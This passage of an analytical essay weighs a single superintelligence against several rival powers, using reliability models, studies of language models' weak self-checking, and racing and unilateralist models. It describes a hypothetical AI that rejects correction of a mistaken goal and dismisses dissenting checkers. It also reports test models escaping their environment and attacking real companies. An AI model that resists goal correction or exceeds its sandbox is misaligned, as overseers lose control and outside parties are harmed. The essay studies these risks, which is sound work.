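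Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the next bug took about four times as long to appear. To reach one failure in a billion hours, with one input a minute, testers would have had to remove about 17 bugs. Finding the last one would have taken about 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use.

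They also warned against treating a long test without joint failures as evidence of independence. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose a shared fault makes them fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would think a three-version system about 300 times safer than it was.

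A superintelligence could run far more tests than NASA, since a million simulated copies would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. But the simulated conditions would have to match the real ones. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that test results predict later failures only if the tests select inputs in the same way as real use. A singleton could simulate every recorded storm and still not know how it would respond to an unprecedented crisis.

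Some failures would also involve the whole world at once, and there is only one world to observe. A singleton would need three thousand years without a global disaster to show, from experience alone and with 95 per cent confidence, that it causes one less than once in a thousand years. Butler and Finelli concluded that, for systems this reliable, engineers must use extrapolation or reasoning that no experiment can confirm to choose between diverse versions and formal proof. A singleton would have to rely on its reasoning too, so it matters how well a mind can check its own reasoning.

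### How well do language models check their own work?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether today's language models correct their own errors as readily as other people's. Tsui inserted the same mistake, such as a claim that 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Everything else stayed the same.

Models are less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error from a user, and Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot. A model that reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases when the error comes from the user, and in 28 per cent when the same error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65 per cent. The average for 14 open-source models was 64.5 per cent. The models could correct the errors when a user made them, so they had the knowledge they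 needed, but they often failed to apply it to their own replies.

Inserting the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training texts that rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake, and found that training one model on 5,306 examples of such corrections cut it by 76 per cent. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot.

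However, Tsui had planted those errors. When models saw their own mistakes attributed to a user, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum, because some of the missed mistakes may reflect missing knowledge. If so, changing the label would not help, since the missing knowledge that caused the mistake would also keep the model from recognising it.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied models that rate their own code. When a model rated solutions in a fresh conversation, working code scored higher than broken code in about 99 per cent of comparisons. When it rated code in the same reply that contained the code, the figure fell to 89 per cent, mainly because scores for broken code rose. The drop depended on the code appearing as the model's own earlier output, and simply telling a model that it had written the code made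 little difference. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but Tsui's models had to reach a correct answer, while these had to grade finished work.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a fresh conversation was not enough to make models reliable judges of their own answers. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged proposed answers in a fresh conversation, without knowing who had written them. The models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, with odds ratios of 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepted half of the others' mistakes, those ratios would mean accepting between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

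Hiding the original answer did not solve the problem either. When a model that had answered wrongly tried the question again without seeing its answer, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers used each verdict as feedback over five rounds, between 67 and 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but approved. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists self-confirming loops like this among the typical failures of self-improving AI systems.

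Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. They had the model identify the smallest visible difference between two conflicting answers, such as which side of the image a shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation decided whether the original answer stood. In their first trial, this caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1 per cent of the right ones. Although the same model did all the work, the question was specific enough for the image to show that an answer was wrong.

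A reviewer from another company may also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by an outside model together found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's greater skill rather than from using two different models. Song also could not confirm that all the records of same-model reviews were unedited model output.

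A model's confidence can help it detect its own mistakes, but how well depends on the type of question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that confidence had much more influence on whether a model rejected its own answer for general-knowledge questions than for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For the second type, the model was more confident in the wrong answers it endorsed than in the right ones.

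### The optimist's reply

An optimist could accept all these findings and still expect a superintelligence to find nearly all of its serious flaws. Unlike the student programmers of 1986, who could not inspect their own brains to see why they had forgotten the 180-degree case, a superintelligence could read its own code and weights, trace how it reached a decision, and test a changed copy of itself before adopting the change. It could also derive formulas from first principles, which would avoid errors such as a misprint copied from a handbook.

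A superintelligence could also build checkers with different training data and methods, and reward them for proving it wrong. It would have enough computing power to give each important decision a thousand checkers and centuries of their combined thinking.

The experiments offer some support for this view. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after training in verification, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. The blind spot Tsui reported also shrank after a little training. The weaknesses of today's models may therefore come from their training, which a superintelligence could change. It would also need to find only the dangerous flaws, before something triggered them.

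### Does the reply work for every flaw?

The reply is convincing for damaged copies and coding errors. A superintelligence could continually verify its stored copies and write programs that it could feasibly prove safe. Rice's theorem would rarely get in the way, because the superintelligence could run only those programs.

A superintelligence could check its code against a specification, but it would have no specification for its billions of learned weights. Reading its own design would therefore help it less in finding flaws in what it had learned. By inspecting the weights, it might learn exactly how it would respond to a famine, but it would still need some standard for deciding whether that response was a mistake.

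A superintelligence would have a large but incomplete advantage in finding gaps in its specification. It could imagine millions of situations and ask the people affected what should happen in each, but it would miss situations it could not imagine and objections from people it did not think to ask. Reviewers who have not read the specification may help find these gaps. In Song's experiment, the two weaker outside models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they did not see the original request. The strongest scored slightly lower, and Song did not test whether these differences were significant.

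Biases are harder for a superintelligence to recognise. By examining its own workings, it might discover that it gives critical reports little weight, but it would use the same bias to decide whether they deserve more. Forecasts whose outcomes are known could correct the bias on some questions. On the rest, checkers with other biases could help, provided that the superintelligence did not choose them badly. If it trained a hundred checkers and kept the ten whose judgement seemed soundest, those ten might well share its bias, since today's AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. Choosing checkers by their record on questions with known answers would be safer, but it would not test their judgement on other questions.

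Reasoning from first principles is only as reliable as its premises. Newton's theory of gravity passed more than a century and a half of tests before astronomers established that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from its predictions. Nobody could have found the error by deriving more results from Newton's laws. A superintelligence could compare theories that start from different premises and look for conditions in which their predictions differ. This might expose some false beliefs before they did harm, but not those shared by all the theories. The singleton could also limit the damage without finding the error, for instance by trying any policy for unfamiliar conditions in one region first. That precaution fails if the unfamiliar conditions arrive everywhere at once.

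The reply is weakest for mistaken goals. The system that reduces reported crime might understand that its designers meant actual crime. But it would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already has, and more crimes would be reported if it changed, so the change looks like a loss. Greater intelligence would help it apply the wrong standard more accurately. A checker with the same goal would agree, and the system would have reason to dismiss a checker with a different one. It could detect a contradiction between two of its goals without outside help, but goals that don't contradict each other can still be wrong.

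Designers could try to avoid this by giving the system a less definite goal, such as doing what people would want if they were well informed. A mistake about what people want would then be a false belief, and their objections would be evidence against it. Demski and colleagues describe a related aim, in which an AI system trusts people enough not to interfere when they try to modify it. But the designers would still have to specify whose wishes count and how to weigh them, and a mistake in that specification would again be a mistaken goal.

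This approach also depends on people keeping the goals that the system is supposed to learn. A singleton that ran schools and news services would influence what the next generation wanted, even unintentionally. After a few generations, people might want low reported crime figures because the system had taught them to. Nobody would then object, and the system would take the lack of complaints as evidence that its goal had been right.

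## Would a world of many powers contain a hidden flaw?

If one power's schools taught people to want low reported crime instead of low crime, a second power with its own schools and courts could still see the difference, and it could carry on if the first collapsed. Supporters of a plural world count on rivals to do both.

### The case for several powers

The writer Ramez Naam contrasts two futures that people hope would be safe. In one, safety depends on a single superintelligence, superbly designed by trustworthy people who built it first. In the other, almost everyone has a powerful AI, and safety comes from checks and balances. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the second future, as with every earlier technology. But he argues that plural societies have proved resilient and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, so the burden of proof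 is on anyone who prefers the first future.

History is a weaker guide here than Naam suggests, because all those concentrated powers had rivals. It shows how badly dictatorships can behave and how other states have restrained them, but not how a well-designed singleton would behave, because there has never been one.

Hanson's post on collective suicide at Overcoming Bias makes a more abstract argument. Suppose your mood changes every month, and you die in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, you need about a thousand safe months in a row. If the risk is one in a thousand each month, your chance of living that long is 37 per cent. Hanson counts any broken thinking that ends in ruin as "suicide", and a world government would have to avoid it for far longer than 83 years. In a decentralised world, other powers take the place of one that destroys itself, so no single power has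 to stay sane for ever.

One reader replied that governments don't change mood at random, since replacing a majority in Congress takes years. Slower changes make each year safer, but a small constant risk still adds up. Hanson's argument is weaker if the risk keeps falling. Suppose a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself in its first century, and halves that risk each century afterwards by correcting its flaws. Its total risk over all time is then at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 per cent.

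Other writers think several powers would find more flaws to begin with. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would spend less on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than a whole ecosystem would. It adds that the public has often found problems in released AI models that the developers' testers missed. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, defines safety as error correction and credits progress in medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge assumptions.

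Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for today's technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes, over limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call such limits brittle because the limits depend on a single chokepoint.

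Some people prefer several powers for reasons other than containment. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would be harmful because of the danger of concentrated power, which would remain even if the system had no hidden flaw.

### What containment requires

A plural world contains a hidden flaw only if four things are true:

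1. The powers' designs differ where the flaw lies.
2. The failure does not spread from one power to another.
3. The other powers can stop the failing one, or outlast it.
4. The survivors can rebuild.

Even if each of these four had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%.

### Do rivals differ where the flaw lies?

Rival powers have some reasons to differ, since they keep secrets from one another and answer to different people. Their differences should help most with mistaken goals, because governments buy one another's machines more readily than they adopt one another's aims. Mistaken goals are also the flaws a singleton is least likely to recognise in itself.

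But rivals train their AI systems on much of the same material, and separately built models already share many errors. A shared training method, such as rewarding models for answers that people rate highly, could also give rivals' systems the same mistaken goal. If five powers trained their systems to please human raters, all five systems might learn to hide bad news.

Rivals also copy what works, as the two firms did when they both adopted the better hiring algorithm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, notes that a few large providers may dominate the market, so a flaw in one model or dataset can reach a whole ecosystem. Similarity between models also helps attackers. According to research summarised in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an input designed to fool one model also fools others to the extent that they share structure.

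Powers could become more alike just by delegating more decisions to similar AI systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found that choices developers made themselves stayed diverse, while choices they left to the AI converged on common defaults. A ministry, however, has more reason than a programmer to question a default.

Shared suppliers are harder to spot, as a small case from 2026 shows. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a contractor called Irregular to test how well their models could attack computer systems. In one test, the models were supposed to attack a fictional company inside a simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the models had internet access by mistake and that the fictional company's name matched a real domain. In a very small fraction of runs, models attacked real systems. Hamit's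 *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) reports that a Meta model broke into an outside company's service. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems and, according to Google, stopped each time it recognised that they were real.

The four developers disclosed these incidents separately over seven weeks, so they looked like unrelated failures at rival companies. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular now attributes them all to one issue. That is the contractor's own account, and The Record quotes a computer scientist who saw a good deal of marketing spin in it. If the account is right, four rivals with separately trained models shared a weakness that comparing the models would not have revealed, because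 it was outside them. Sharing a supplier also meant that Irregular could correct the fault for all its customers at once, but this helps only if the first failures are small enough to leave time for a correction.

### The chance of losing everything

Suppose the world consists of five equal powers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of carrying a fatal hidden flaw. The expected loss is 5 × 0.02 × 1/5 = 0.02 of the world. A single power that controlled everything and had a 2 per cent chance of such a flaw would have the same expected loss, so dividing the world doesn't reduce it.

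Having many powers changes how the damage is distributed. A singleton has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. With five powers that fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6 per cent, but the chance that all five fail is only 0.02⁵, or about 0.000000003.

The beta-factor model for pumps and valves can show the effect of a flaw that all the powers share. If that flaw accounts for 30 per cent of each power's risk, it destroys all five with probability 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. Five separate flaws coincide with probability 0.014⁵, which is negligible, so the chance of losing everything is about 0.006. That is less than a third of the singleton's 0.02 but nearly two million times higher than if the failures were independent.

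| Share of each power's risk that is common to all | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000003 |
| 10% | 0.002 |
| 30% | 0.006 |
| 77% | 0.015 |
| All | 0.02 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The 77 per cent figure is how often one leading AI model failed when another did in the 2026 financial test, but misclassifying a passage in a financial report is very different from having a fatal flaw. With a 30 per cent common share, two powers would bring the chance of losing everything down to about 0.0062, and fifty would bring it to 0.006. Reducing the common share to 10 per cent would help far more than adding powers.

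Powers could also fail together without sharing any component, because the task itself might be harder than anyone expects. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that building a safe superintelligence is very hard. If it is, each power has a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and if it isn't, no power has a flaw. Each power's overall risk is still 2 per cent, but all five fail with probability 0.1 × 0.2⁵ = 0.000032. This is 10,000 times the figure for independent failures, but still about 600 times lower than the singleton's risk.

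### Can distance keep a failure from spreading?

These figures assume that a failure in one power does not spread to the others. With five powers, a failure has more places to start, so spread matters a great deal. If one in five of these failures went on to destroy everybody, the chance of total loss would be about 0.096 × 0.2 = 0.019, almost the same as for a singleton.

A failure can cross a border through shared equipment, trade, an infected program or a deliberate attack. Distance and physical isolation are the strongest protection against most of these, so a separate continent is safer than a separate department, and a settlement on another planet is safer still. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could run a settlement there in real time. But a faulty program could still arrive by radio, so the settlement would also have to refuse some messages.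 It could survive without Earth only if it could make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts.

Isolation wastes resources because regions cannot help one another. Suppose each of five regions has a one-in-ten chance of losing its harvest in a given year, independently of the others. If they can ship grain to one another, two regions' worth of reserves will cover all the losses in 99.1 per cent of years. If they can't, each region needs its own full reserve, which takes two and a half times as much grain in total. Isolated powers would also have to make the same discoveries separately, and would lose the pooled experience that lets copies of one system learn so quickly.

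Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, argue that political centralisation gave China lower taxes and faster population growth than Europe in peacetime, but made it more vulnerable to occasional population shocks. This fits the idea that fragmentation has disadvantages in good years but helps in bad ones. However, China and Europe both recovered from their shocks, so this rough historical comparison only covers setbacks of different sizes, not total loss.

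Isolation also doesn't protect the powers from a flaw they shared before they separated. If two isolated settlements ran the same program, and a particular date triggered a fault in it, both would fail on that day.

A cheaper alternative is to keep the links but limit what can pass through them. Quebec trades electricity with its neighbours through converters, which kept their 2003 blackout from spreading to it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the software example of the seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of a computer system that keeps the other parts separate. Each part can access only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one part gains little. Mathematical proofs support the isolation, and vehicles using seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

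Powers could apply the same principle by trading grain but never trading control software. Mistakes can still spread through the exchanges they allow, though. If powers share scientific results, they can share a convincing mistake that no access rule will identify.

### Stopping or outlasting the power that fails

If a flaw makes a power dangerous instead of causing it to collapse, its rivals have to stop it, not just survive. The legal scholar Ilya Somin describes two ways in which free societies have helped to end totalitarian regimes. They overthrew Nazi Germany by force, and their example encouraged unrest and reform in the Soviet bloc. A global regime would have no rivals to overthrow it or to inspire reform by example.

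According to Econlib, a totalitarian state that coexists with free ones has to let its future leaders see the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they see may weaken their loyalty. Rivals therefore force a power to let in evidence against its own beliefs. But this depends on new leaders replacing old ones, and a superintelligence would not grow old. It might study its rivals and copy their inventions without ever doubting its own goals.

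Force works only if the other powers are strong enough together. Germany's enemies had more people, factories and fuel than Germany, and they still needed years of war to win. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader that can attack before the second power catches up and prepares its defence permanently disables that power. If the leader is the power with the flaw, the world of many powers becomes a singleton with that flaw.

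Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to promote competition, make AI widely available for defence and have several regulators instead of one. They concede that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course. Their case for resilience mainly concerns people misusing ordinary AI, so it offers limited support for using rivals to contain a superintelligence.

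Other powers can more easily outlast a failing one when its flaw harms only itself. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson gives an example of a slow flaw. He imagines a world run by futarchy, in which people choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks futarchy might be able to run a world, though present forms of government can't. If its goal were to preserve itself and please its residents, it could suppress every rival while cultural drift gradually shrank the population towards extinction, without anyone feeling a crisis. In a world of many powers, one whose population was not shrinking would eventually take over the empty land.

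Hanson relies on competition to remove powers with fatal flaws, but competition favors powers that survive and grow, whether or not they govern well. A power that mistreats its own people without becoming weaker will not disappear. A flaw that made a power more ruthless might even help it expand. The flaw could then become more common, and every surviving power might have it.

Rivals also have to learn of a failure before they can respond to it. Google didn't think Gemini's break-ins warranted public disclosure, since they had caused the companies no harm. A state that admitted to a dangerous flaw might invite an attack, so it would have more reason to keep quiet. Konwinski proposes doing frontier research in the open, where anyone can find mistakes. Openness would make flaws easier to notice, but it would also make designs easier to copy, so the powers would share more flaws.

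### When is total loss worse than its share?

Five powers and one power have the same expected loss, so there is reason to prefer five only if losing the whole world is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth of it. The usual argument that it is worse is that survivors of a partial loss can recover what was lost.

Suppose the survivors of a disaster can increase the world's output by 2 per cent a year until it returns to its old level. Recovery takes about 11 years if one power of five is destroyed and about 81 years if four are destroyed, but it never happens if all five are destroyed.

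These losses can be compared in years of world output. If one power fails, the world loses about 1.2 years of output before the survivors catch up. If all five fail, it loses a thousand years of output, assuming it would otherwise have lasted another thousand years. The singleton's expected loss is then 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 years of output. Five powers with independent failures have an expected loss of about 0.12 years. If 30 per cent of their risk is common, the expected loss is about 6.1 years, nearly all of it from the shared flaw.

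The comparison changes if we count only the people alive at the time. Five powers lose the same share of this population on average as one does, and rebuilding does not bring back the dead. Losing everyone is disproportionately worse than losing some people only if we also value what survivors could have restored or created, such as later generations, knowledge and free institutions.

A few survivors must also be able to recover. If at least three of the five powers had to survive, the chance of an unrecoverable loss would rise from 0.000000003 to about 0.00008 with independent failures. That is still about 250 times lower than the singleton's risk, but the powers might depend on one another in ways that are more damaging than needing a minimum number of survivors. Trade encourages them to specialise. If one power made all the advanced chips, its collapse could leave the other four unable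 to repair their own machines. In 1970, farmers could replace the blighted corn because seed companies still had seed without the Texas cytoplasm. Survivors would likewise need their own copies of whatever they could not reinvent quickly.

Recovery can also eliminate the diversity that made it possible. If one power of five survived and resettled the world, its design would probably run everything, and any undiscovered flaw in it would then be everywhere. Its people would have to deliberately create powers with different designs while they had urgent reasons to copy the one that had worked.

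## When do more powers lower the risk, and when do they raise it?

Five powers looked much safer than one in those calculations because all five had to fail before the world was beyond recovery. But some disasters take only one failure. If any of the five could accidentally release an engineered virus that killed everybody, the other four would offer no protection, and each would be another place where the accident could happen.

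### When one failure is enough

A ship with five hatches below the waterline sinks if somebody leaves one open, so each extra hatch makes it less safe. Suppose each of N powers has a probability q of ruining everybody, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)ᴺ, which leaves

P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

When q is 0.005, the risk is 0.5 per cent with one power, 2.5 per cent with five and 22 per cent with fifty.

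Shared flaws lower the risk here. If the five powers always made the same mistake at the same time, there would be one chance of ruining the world instead of five, and the risk would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent. Design diversity protects against dangers that require every power to fail, but it makes dangers that any one power can cause alone more likely.

The difference matters for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for having several superintelligences. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A singleton would then have a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the superintelligences would be friendly and could advocate for humanity. Even if most were hostile, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

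If each of five superintelligences independently has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 41 per cent, the chance that at least two are is 8 per cent, and the chance that all five are is 0.001 per cent. So five are about four times as safe as one if a single friendly superintelligence can protect people, slightly less safe if it takes two, and almost hopeless if a single hostile one can destroy everybody. Rivals built by similar methods would be more likely to turn out all friendly or all hostile, which would bring all three figures closer to 10 per cent.

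### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could end arms races, prevent a race to colonise space that would use up shared resources, and stop one group from using a decisive technological lead to harm the rest.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means the death of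 at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. N in the formula would then be the number of people with the weapon, which could be far larger than the number of governments.

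Superintelligence could make such inventions easier to find. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls them "recipes for ruin" and argues that making each AI system safe would not remove the danger, because people could build or modify others without the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Some groups do want mass death. Nielsen cites a historian's account that police raids on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people.

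Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require both near-perfect policing and effective global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the recordings for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would be necessary because one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else. If each of 200 states had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving a fatal gap, the chance of at least one gap would be 87 per cent.

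He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately leaves most objections to surveillance and world government for others to weigh. He does mention that a harmful ideology might capture a world government, which might then never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

Pluralists can reply that societies have usually managed dangerous inventions by dealing with problems as they arise. Nielsen considers this the best sceptical response. For example, governments could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use AI for defence. He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions could adapt quickly enough to a sudden jump in capability. The reply is therefore strongest for dangers preceded by small warnings.

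A singleton would also offer no protection against some black balls. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom notes that scientists had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it could, and they had made a similar mistake in that calculation, the first test would have killed everyone. He has a separate category for technologies that even well-coordinated powers would use because they wrongly believed them to be safe. A singleton with the same false belief would use them too.

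### The unilateralist's curse

Several independent calculations might expose a mistake like the one about lithium, but they help only if a power that finds the mistake can stop the others from going ahead. Otherwise, having more powers makes it more likely that one will miscalculate and act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when everyone wants what is best for the world.

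In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and releases them. The world then gets the policy that only the most optimistic nation supported.

Their model gives a plan a true value, V, which is negative if the plan is harmful. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the harmful plan for a good one. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is

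1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ,

which is about 50 per cent for four agents, 58 per cent for five and 97 per cent for twenty. No agent has to be selfish or biased. The most optimistic estimate decides, and the most optimistic of many estimates is likely to be too high. The winners of auctions tend to overpay for the same reason.

A single decision-maker would remove this effect, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rule allowing only the tallest person to act would too. Among five agents, such a rule would cut the chance of carrying out the harmful plan from 58 to 16 per cent. If the five instead held a majority vote and respected the result, the chance would be 3 per cent, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. So the agents don't need a singleton if they can all keep to a vote, and the vote is safer than one agent's judgement.

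The vote protects them only if no one defies it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, one of which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four would have to stop it by force or accept its decision.

Giving every power a veto creates the opposite problem. If the plan is good (V = +1), each agent has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it. If all five must agree, they will block it 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this may happen in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

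The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done a great deal of good, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The writer thinks a general rule of conformity would slow progress, because social pressure and punishment already discourage dissent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history overall. They suggest that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference.

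The objection is weaker where one mistake would be irreversible, since the benefits of many successful experiments could not make up for it. But another of the writer's examples supports the pluralists even there. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and prevented a possible disaster by not passing it on to superiors who might have acted on it. A singleton whose parts could never refuse an order would lose that protection.

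The 3 per cent figure for majority voting also depends on errors being independent. A commenter on the post points out that if most people take their opinions from one source, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the source itself.

### Racing to build the first AI

The curse affects powers that want the same outcome. Rivals face a further danger because each has a reason to take risks to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus s, builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

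A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. All n teams therefore choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. No team gains by changing its safety level when the two are equal, which happens when

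s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five. So the teams' enmity can matter as much as their number.

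Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows both teams' skills. The leader then knows how close its rival is and cuts its precautions accordingly.

More teams can also make the race safer, but only when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3 per cent risk for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. They still recommend merging teams in most cases.

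The pluralist's best reply is that the racing model assumes the first AI will be extremely powerful and only one team can win, so the teams are competing for a prize close to a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous where opponents have significant power. The model is therefore partly an argument against the struggle to become the only power. A plural world in which the runner-up kept most of what it valued would have low enmity and, by the model's formula, much less risk. But it would remain safe only if no later invention offered a similar prize.

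### War and the erosion of values

Even without a race, separate powers can go to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that, if humanity is likely enough to become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between superintelligences, taking a one-time chance on a single superintelligence could be safer. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a war that ruins everybody adds up to about 2 per cent over two centuries, the same as the hidden-flaw risk assumed earlier for a singleton. The number of pairs that could fight rises from one with two powers to ten with five. A singleton could suffer a civil war, but one strong enough to fit Bostrom's definition could suppress a rebellion before it spread.

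Competition could also change what the powers value, even without violence. Bostrom raises this concern in *What is a Singleton?* and develops it in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Evolution favours whatever spreads, which may not be what people consider good. The result could be minds that work constantly and enjoy nothing, or that are not conscious at all.

The change could be slow enough for people to overlook. Suppose 1 per cent of a population gives up leisure and art and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 2 per cent. The first group would make up half the population after about 470 years and 99 per cent after about 940. A singleton could prevent this by shifting the advantage to other groups, for instance by taxing growth gained by giving up leisure.

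Competition may mainly favour patience, however. A group that loves art could spend as little on it now as its rivals do, and enjoy it later when expansion ends. But its values would survive only if it stayed committed to them through centuries of spending so little on art. A singleton that protected some ways of life from competition would have to choose which ones, and if it chose wrongly, no group with different values could outgrow its influence.

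### An illustration: one power or five?

This comparison uses invented numbers. As before, the hidden-flaw risk is 0.02 for one power and 0.006 for five with a 30 per cent common share. Each power also has a separate probability q = 0.005 of ruining everybody by itself.

With one power, the chance of avoiding both dangers is 0.98 × 0.995, so the total risk is about 0.025. With five, it is 0.994 × 0.995⁵, so the total risk is about 0.031. Five powers reduce the first danger by 0.014 but add about 0.020 to the second. The totals are equal when

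0.98 × (1 − q) = 0.994 × (1 − q)⁵,

which gives q ≈ 0.0035. Below that, five powers are safer, and above it one is. Any risk of war lowers the break-even point.

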